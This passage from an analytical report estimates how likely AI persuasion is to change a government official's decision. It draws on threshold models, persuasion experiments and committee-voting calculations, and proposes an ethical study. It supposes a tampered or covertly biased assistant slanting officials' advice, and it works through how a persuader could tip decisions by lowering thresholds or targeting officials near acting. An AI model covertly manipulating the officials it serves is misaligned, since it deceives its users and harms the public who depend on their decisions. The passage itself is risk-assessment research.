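| Official's own assistant | High among officials who use one | Potentially long and repeated, though many requests are only searches | Often high, and slow to fall without feedback | Low for a slanted answer, higher for an invented fact |
| Unsolicited message | High for delivery, but legislators answered only 15 percent of AI letters | Usually one letter and at most one reply | Low | Uncertain, because the only measured rates involve a 2020 model |
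| False identity | Low for any one official | Mostly short in the known cases | High until the official has doubts | High once the official asks the real person |
| Staff and advisers | High | Potentially long for staff, none for the official | High, because the official trusts the adviser | Low unless staff disclose their use of AI |

These ratings are judgments, because only letters have been tested in an experiment on officials. They suggest that outsiders have the least control over the routes with the most contact and trust. A shipbuilder can write to a minister but can't normally decide what the minister's chatbot will recommend. The chatbot's developer could, as could someone who tampered with it, but there appears to be no public record of anyone altering an assistant to push an official towards a policy. Better personal data wouldn't give an outsider that control. It might make a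 letter more plausible, but nobody would have to answer it.

An assistant could also slant its advice without anyone intending it, for instance because its training material favoured one side. The slant would reach many officials if a government bought one product for all of them. In August 2025, OpenAI agreed to offer ChatGPT to the entire US federal workforce for $1 for a year, so officials in different departments who seek a second opinion may be asking the same model.

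## Estimating the effect on one official

An AI's chance of changing one official's decision depends on every step from reaching the official to the decision itself. Researchers have measured some of these steps, mostly on volunteers, but nobody has measured the whole sequence. An estimate can combine the measured steps with guesses for the rest, if it makes clear which numbers are guesses. The last step needs the most care, because a change of opinion doesn't necessarily change the decision.

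### The action threshold

Doctors face a similar problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived how likely the disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to an official. Let B be the gain from acting when acting is right, C the cost of acting when it is wrong, and p the official's probability that it is right. Acting is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

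p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose a minister is considering a contract for patrol ships. A good contract would bring a gain of 1, and a bad one would bring a loss of 9, counting the wasted money, the inquiry and perhaps the minister's post. The threshold is 9 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.9.

A 14-point shift, about what Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured in volunteers, would take a minister who is 0.40 sure to 0.54, which is not enough to sign the contract. The same shift would take a minister who is 0.80 sure to 0.94, which is enough. When the stakes are high, the shift therefore changes the decisions only of people who are already close to acting, and most people are not. If mistakes did little harm and the threshold were 0.5, the shift would lead the first minister to sign and make no difference to the second, who would have signed anyway.

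This treats a rating on an opinion scale as a probability, which is only a rough approximation. Someone who rates a contract at 40 out of 100 may not think it has a 40 percent chance of being right.

A persuader can also lower the threshold instead of raising the official's confidence. If an AI convinces the minister that the navy could resell a bad ship, C might fall from 9 to 4 and the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8. A minister who is 0.85 sure would then sign without becoming any surer. The threshold also depends on personal values. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) shows this for patients who weigh a treatment's harms more heavily than its benefits. A minister who gives C twice the weight, 18 instead of 9, has a threshold of 18 ÷ 19, or about 0.95.

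The petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues fit this model, since most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed. People's sense of having learned something correlated strongly with changes in their opinions (0.87 across versions of the conversation in the first experiment) but not with signing (−0.15). More information may have little effect on people who already agree and only need a reason to act now.

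There is some evidence that professionals behave as the model predicts. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, invented cases of lung clots and leukaemia and told them the probability above which treatment was justified. Fewer chose to treat as this threshold rose. A version of the model that added intuition and regret predicted their choices better than the calculation alone. Because participants were given the threshold, the experiment doesn't show that physicians work one out for themselves.

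### Tipping a decision without moving the average

The two-minister example assumes that each minister moves by the average amount. But if the 14-point average came from one minister in four moving by 56 points while the others did not move, a quarter of the ministers who started at 0.40 would reach 0.96 and sign.

A persuader can produce such uneven shifts even in perfectly rational listeners. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who convicts only when guilt is more likely than innocence. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge acquits everyone if there is no evidence, and convicts only the guilty 30 percent if the investigation is perfect.

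The prosecutor does better with an investigation that recommends conviction for all the guilty and some of the innocent. Suppose that, of every 100 defendants, it recommends convicting the 30 who are guilty and 10 who are innocent. A recommendation then means a 75 percent chance of guilt, so the judge follows it and convicts 40 percent of defendants. The prosecutor can include up to 30 innocent defendants, which lowers the chance of guilt to 50 percent and raises convictions to 60 percent. The judge's average estimate of the chance of guilt stays at 30 percent throughout, so a study of average opinion would find no effect.

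The highest possible share of convictions is the starting belief divided by the threshold, here 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60 percent. With a threshold of 0.9, it falls to 33 percent. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) therefore treats the threshold as a measure of how hard someone is to persuade away from a safe default. The calculation assumes that the judge knows how the investigation works and that the prosecutor can't hide its results. An official talking with an AI usually knows much less about how the AI chose its evidence.

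### Low, middle and high cases

The estimate below is the chance that one attempt to start a conversation changes an official's decision from no to yes. "Measured" inputs come from studies of AI conversations, though always with volunteers. "Borrowed" inputs come from another group or another kind of message, and "assumed" inputs have no measurement behind them.

- **Conversation (borrowed).** The low value combines the 1.7 percent of voters who answered one campaign's texts, as Tadepalli reports, with the tenth of them who stayed for an hour. The middle value combines the 15 percent of AI letters that legislators' offices answered with a fifth who stay. The high value is the share of invited Brazilian mayors who attended a briefing.
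- **Immediate shift (measured).** The low and high values are the average conversation and the most persuasive conversations in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The middle value is the 13.9 points from the contests with experts.
- **Officials' response (borrowed).** Coppock, Ekins and Kirby found that newspaper columns moved policy professionals 48 percent as far as a panel, with a range from 21 to 82 percent.
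- **Suspicion (measured, except the high value).** Seeing the AI's instructions halved the shift in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning cut it by 28 percent. The high value assumes that the official trusts the AI.
- **Fading (measured, except the high value).** About 14 percent of the effect remained after five to ten months, and about 39 percent after one month. The high value assumes a decision within days.
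- **Closeness to the threshold (assumed).** The middle value supposes that officials' confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100, so that 1 percent of them are within each point below the threshold.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a real conversation | 0.17% | 3% | 38% | 220 |
| Immediate shift in volunteers (points) | 9.4 | 13.9 | 15.9 | 1.7 |
| Officials' response, as a share of volunteers' | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 3.9 |
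| Share left after suspicion | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1 | 2 |
| Share left at the time of decision | 0.14 | 0.39 | 1 | 7 |
| Officials within each point below the threshold | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4 |
| **Result** | | | | |
| Shift left at the time of decision (points) | 0.14 | 1.9 | 13 | |
| Chance of a changed decision, given a conversation | 0.07% | 1.9% | 26% | |
| Chance of a changed decision, per attempt | 1 in 850,000 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 10 | |

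In the middle case, for example, the remaining shift is 13.9 × 0.48 × 0.72 × 0.39, or 1.9 points. If each point tips 1 percent of officials, the conversation tips 1.9 percent of those who have it, and 3 percent of that is about 1 in 1,800.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the chance that a conversation happens. With every other input at its middle value, raising this chance from its low value to its high value moves the estimate from 1 in 31,000 to 1 in 140. Doing the same with the AI's persuasiveness moves it only from 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 1,600. This supports Simon's view that attention is the harder problem, and it means a more persuasive model would add little to the risk from unsolicited messages.

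The remaining shift can be compared with a separate guess by the 12 experts whom Chen and colleagues consulted. They expected an ad to have 14 percent as much effect in a real campaign as in a survey, with answers from 1 to 60 percent. Applying these percentages to 13.9 points gives 1.9 points, with a range from 0.1 to 8.3. This is close to the middle case, but partly by luck, because the experts were thinking of voters who ignore video ads.

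An official's own AI assistant could make every input high at once, because the official has already started the conversation, trusts the assistant, and may consult it on the day of the decision. If reach, suspicion and fading caused no loss and the other inputs were at their middle values, an assistant that argued for the contract would change about 6.7 percent of decisions, or 1 in 15.

A biased assistant would probably argue less openly than that. In the field experiment by Kalla and colleagues, eight weeks of covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation, which would lower the estimate to about 1 in 160. The e-book study by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggests that the estimate could be higher for an official who often raises the subject.

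All these figures stop at the official's own decision, which a department may still fail to carry out.

### Committees and other groups

Many decisions need the agreement of several people. Suppose a contract needs the votes of at least five of a committee's nine members, each member has a 10 percent chance of voting for it, and they decide independently. The chance of approval is about 0.09 percent. If persuasion raises each member's chance to 20 percent, the chance of approval rises to about 2 percent, roughly 22 times as high.

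A group gives much less protection when a persuader needs only one member, for example to leak a draft or ask for a delay. If the persuader approaches twenty officials and has a 2 percent chance of persuading each, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 percent.

Both calculations assume that officials are persuaded independently, which would be less likely if they shared an AI adviser. If all nine committee members consult the same assistant and its argument convinces either all of them or none, a 20 percent chance of persuading each member is also a 20 percent chance of persuading the committee, ten times the figure under independence. For the twenty officials, complete dependence instead cuts the chance that at least one is persuaded from 33 percent to 2 percent.

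Partial dependence between members' votes can also raise the chance of five votes. Suppose the assistant's answers favour the contract half the time, and each member has a 35 percent chance of voting for it when they do and a 5 percent chance when they don't. Each member's average chance is still 20 percent, but the chance of five votes is about 9 percent instead of 2 percent.

Members' votes are also not independent, because members discuss the issue with each other. A persuaded member can win over colleagues, or a sceptic can expose a weak argument before anyone votes. None of the AI persuasion experiments described here measured which happens more often.

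### Common errors

The number of votes a shift in opinion adds depends on how many people it moves past the threshold. A 14-point shift adds 14 votes in 100 only if opinions are spread evenly around the threshold. In a nine-member committee with a threshold of 0.9, it adds no votes if all the members start at 0.40 and nine if they all start at 0.80.

The immediate effect is also likely to overstate the effect on a decision that comes much later, because persuasion can fade. How much it fades depends on how support is measured. In the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, 57 percent of the chatbot's effect on the five-point scale remained after five weeks (0.206 of 0.363 points). On the yes-or-no measure of support for the tuition policy, only 38 percent remained (about 5 of 13 percentage points).

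Some officials may be persuaded even when the average effect is near zero. Wise and colleagues found no significant average effect for the chatbot that argued for a smaller defence budget, but reported that political moderates were more likely to lower their preferred spending after talking with it. That comparison was weak, but the general point doesn't depend on it. If none of the 50 officials in a trial changed their decision, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. At that rate, a persuader who needed to change the decision of any one of twenty officials would succeed about 70 percent of the time.

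Finally, a panel average is a poor forecast for one person. The average shift of 13.9 points is precise because it comes from thousands of conversations. If individual changes vary around it with a standard deviation of 20 points, 95 percent of people would fall between a shift of 25 points against the AI's position and 53 points towards it. Some of that variation would come from careless answering, but nobody can tell in advance where a particular minister would fall.

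### A study that would replace the guesses

An experiment with consenting officials could measure most of the borrowed and assumed inputs. Serving civil servants, councillors and military officers would take the same test as an online panel:

1. Each participant reads a file on an invented procurement decision, states how likely the contract is to be right, and says how sure they would need to be before signing. The gap between the two answers measures closeness to the threshold.
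2. A computer assigns the participant to an AI that gives neutral background, an AI that openly argues for the contract, or an assistant that favours it without saying so. Everyone has agreed beforehand that their assistant might be biased.
3. Half of each group can consult an aide who checks claims.
4. Participants decide on the same day, after two weeks or after three months, with the delay chosen at random. They sign their decision and defend it before a panel of former officials.

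If officials responded 48 percent as strongly as volunteers, the expected shift would be 6.7 points. Detecting it would take about 140 officials per group, assuming a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for starting opinions. Detecting a rise in signed contracts from 10 to 20 percent would take about 200 per group, and detecting the 1.9-point rise in the middle case would take more than 4,000. The study could therefore improve the inputs but not directly confirm the final estimate.

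Reach and engagement are harder to study ethically. Researchers could send invitations openly and count how many officials start a conversation and stay in it, but officials may respond differently to a university than to a lobbyist or an impostor. Covert messages would be more realistic, but they would deceive people who exercise public power, and a changed decision could harm members of the public who never agreed to take part. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports that Reddit's chief legal officer called the researchers' conduct in the University of Zurich's covert Reddit trial "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

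To run the study ethically, researchers would therefore use invented decisions, exclude classified material and participants' private records, and tell every participant afterwards which claims were false or selective. They should also limit what they publish. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues released only 24 example transcripts, partly because someone could train a persuasive model on conversations labelled with their results, and transcripts from officials would be even more sensitive.

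Even this study would leave out much of the risk in a real decision, because signing an invented contract can't end a career or get anyone killed. Officials who volunteer to talk with a persuasive AI may also be more open to it than those who refuse.
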